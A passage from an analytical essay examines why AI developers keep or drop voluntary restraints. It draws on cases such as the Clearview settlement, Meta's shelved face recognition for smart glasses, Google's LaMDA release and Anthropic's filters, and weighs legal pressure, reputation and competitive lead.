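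Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, comes close to this second case. *In re: Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion from July 2026, describes a start-up too short of capital to make a large immediate payment to the people who had sued. The two sides agreed instead on a payment equivalent to 23% of the company's shares, due if Clearview was sold or listed on the stock market. The court threw out this settlement because nobody had separately represented the class members who would get least from it. More than six years after the newspaper exposé that led to the lawsuits, there was still no final settlement.

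A court order had more effect. Clearview originally had private customers, including companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. Its 2022 settlement of a separate case with the American Civil Liberties Union permanently barred it from giving private parties access except in compliance with the Illinois law. According to Hamilton, its only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors. This shows that the law can restrict a company that money damages hardly deter, though the restraint was not voluntary.

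All this supports Sotala's remark that start-ups can risk being careless because they have less to lose. But law does not explain every case. No statute governed the length of Bing conversations or the time spent testing new models, and even California's law lets a developer withdraw a promise like Anthropic's. In the military case, the government used the law against the company that kept the restraint.

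### Reputation, and whether anyone would notice

Meta's plan for face recognition in its smart glasses is the best evidence that concern for reputation can restrain a developer, but only weakly. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), ethical concerns and technical problems kept the feature out of the first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021. Meta later made an internal plan, which it did not carry out, to offer the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind. Critics would find it hardest to object to those users having it.

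In June 2026 WIRED found inactive code for the feature in the glasses' companion app. Meta removed it one day later, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). By then the software was on 50 million phones. In September the company still said that it had shipped nothing to consumers and had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). The publicity led Meta to remove the code but evidently not to drop the plan.

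That month, parents in Illinois and California sued Meta over the unreleased feature. They accuse the company of using Facebook and Instagram photographs to develop it, according to Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*. Meta calls the suit meritless. If the parents win, a developer could be liable for building such a system before selling it, which would make it riskier to keep a withheld capability ready for release at a more favorable time.

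Concern for its reputation did not stop Google from releasing a chatbot built on LaMDA. Its leaders had explained to employees why a wrong answer would hurt the company, but within weeks, in early 2023, they announced the chatbot. Google's reputation could also suffer if it looked slow, and by then this worried the company more than looking careless.

OpenAI's testing periods may also have shrunk partly because outsiders were unlikely to notice. The company had never stated a minimum, so they learned of the change only because testers talked to a newspaper. By contrast, if Google had started selling face search, the public could have seen it in the company's price list on the first day.

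But many restraints ended despite public attention. Google and Anthropic both gave public reasons for withdrawing their promises, and press coverage of OpenAI's deleted ban on military use did not bring the ban back. Public attention makes it more embarrassing to loosen a restraint, but a company with a presentable argument can tolerate that. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the 2025 audit, found that the companies with high scores tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These companies are among the most closely watched, but they are also mostly large, with staff to write the disclosures that the audit counted, so the scores don't show that being watched made them behave better.

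### A lead over rivals

A developer that is ahead can more easily delay deployment, as Google did with LaMDA until ChatGPT appeared and OpenAI did with GPT-4. The 2013 race model predicts this, and Askell and colleagues also note that a front-runner with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

Some developers held back even though they were behind, so having a lead doesn't explain their restraint. OpenAI limited access to its voice-cloning tool while start-ups were selling cloned voices, and Google announced that it would not sell face identification when Amazon was already doing so.

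In both cases the developer lagged behind competitors in a side business. Google Cloud mainly earns its money by renting out computers, and OpenAI from its general-purpose models. Most of the restraints that developers dropped were closer to their main business. Releasing LaMDA, admitting developers without review, shortening the tests of a flagship model and giving up the promise to pause all affected how fast a company could grow or keep up in the product it depended on. Refusing to depict public figures irritated users of ChatGPT itself. So a restraint seems to last longer if it affects a product the company could do without, or if it removes only a small part of the main product, as the weapons filters do.

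This pattern fits more of the table than any one of the seven explanations, but that fit deserves some suspicion because the pattern was drawn from the same nineteen cases it explains. It also has exceptions. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 even though military work was not its main business. Two restraints from 2026 will provide a better test. If the pattern is right, OpenAI's limit on who may use the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra should outlast its decision to shelve a whole flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

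### What the cases do to the four premises

The argument for loosening a restraint works only if all four of its premises hold in that case. If one fails, the developer has no compelling reason to loosen that restraint, though the same premise may still hold in other cases.

Anthropic's filters weaken the premise that the lasting restraints withheld something useful, because the filters block answers that hardly any customer wants and better engineering has removed most of their side effects. OpenAI's refusal to name people in photographs weakens the premise much less, because blind users lost something they valued.

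The premise that a developer would gain by loosening a restraint is false for closed weights, because releasing them would lose the developer money. It is also weaker than it looks for Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, because the ban benefits Anthropic by keeping competitors from training on Claude's answers.

Voice cloning and face identification count against the rivalry premise, because competitors sold both for years without taking much business from OpenAI or Google. But LaMDA supports the premise about as clearly as a single case can. Anthropic's withdrawn promise supports it too, because the company gave its competitors as the reason for withdrawing it.

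The no-offset premise is weakest for Google's refusal to sell face recognition and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. In both cases, the developer had the product, a customer was ready to pay, and a competitor supplied it, yet something outweighed the gain from selling. Google may have wanted little more than to avoid trouble over a minor product. Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence against the premise because keeping its limits caused trouble.

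### Replies on behalf of the loosening argument

Most of the restraints that lasted cost the developers little revenue. Face recognition would have been a small product for Google, as cloned voices would have been for OpenAI. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it more, and when the company refused the Pentagon's terms, it knew it was risking more than one contract.

The argument could also be circular. If the only sign that a restraint was cheap is that the developer kept it, no case could count against the argument. A fair version would estimate each restraint's cost beforehand and predict that developers drop any that cost more than a certain share of revenue. Nobody appears to have done this. A restraint's cost can also change, as Anthropic's filters show. Accepting the reply therefore leaves a smaller claim, that developers loosen the restraints they can't make cheap.

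Some restraints may have lasted because AI systems were not yet valuable enough to strain them. Google's weapons pledge is good evidence for this, because Google kept it while military AI was a modest market and dropped it after the market had grown. The most valuable use of AI may be automating developers' own AI research, which had barely begun by 2025.

However, the losses from an accident grow along with the profits. Multiplying both g and L by ten doesn't change whether the inequality above holds. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, when its models were worth more than ever, because they could also do more damage. Those halts lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer would hold back for a year.

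The inequality also shows that the reply is hardest to answer for very large harms, because the gain from loosening can keep growing but a company cannot lose more than everything it owns. Askell and colleagues make this point about catastrophes, which a company may underweight because it could never pay for the damage. Possible losses can keep pace with possible profits when the harm is on the scale of a privacy lawsuit, but not when it is much larger. The restraint then depends on what the company's leaders care about besides money, though nothing in the record from 2019 to 2025 tests this.

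One careless developer is enough to cause some harms, even when others show restraint. In 2024, according to MacRumors, two Harvard students identified strangers on the Boston subway by combining Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service. Meta had chosen to leave facial recognition out of the glasses, but that did not protect the people the students filmed.

The careful developer's restraint still affects how often this happens. The students had to connect two companies' products themselves, whereas a built-in feature could reach every wearer, and the maker of the glasses sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. One company's restraint therefore does some good against harms that add up person by person, such as harassment or fraud, even if another company has none. It may do almost no good against a harm that needs to happen only once, such as the release of an engineered disease.

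Only a rule that also binds careless companies would help with the second kind of harm, because restraint by careful companies does not prevent it. The Clearview order is a small example of such a rule. It barred the company from selling to most private buyers but let it keep selling to the police.
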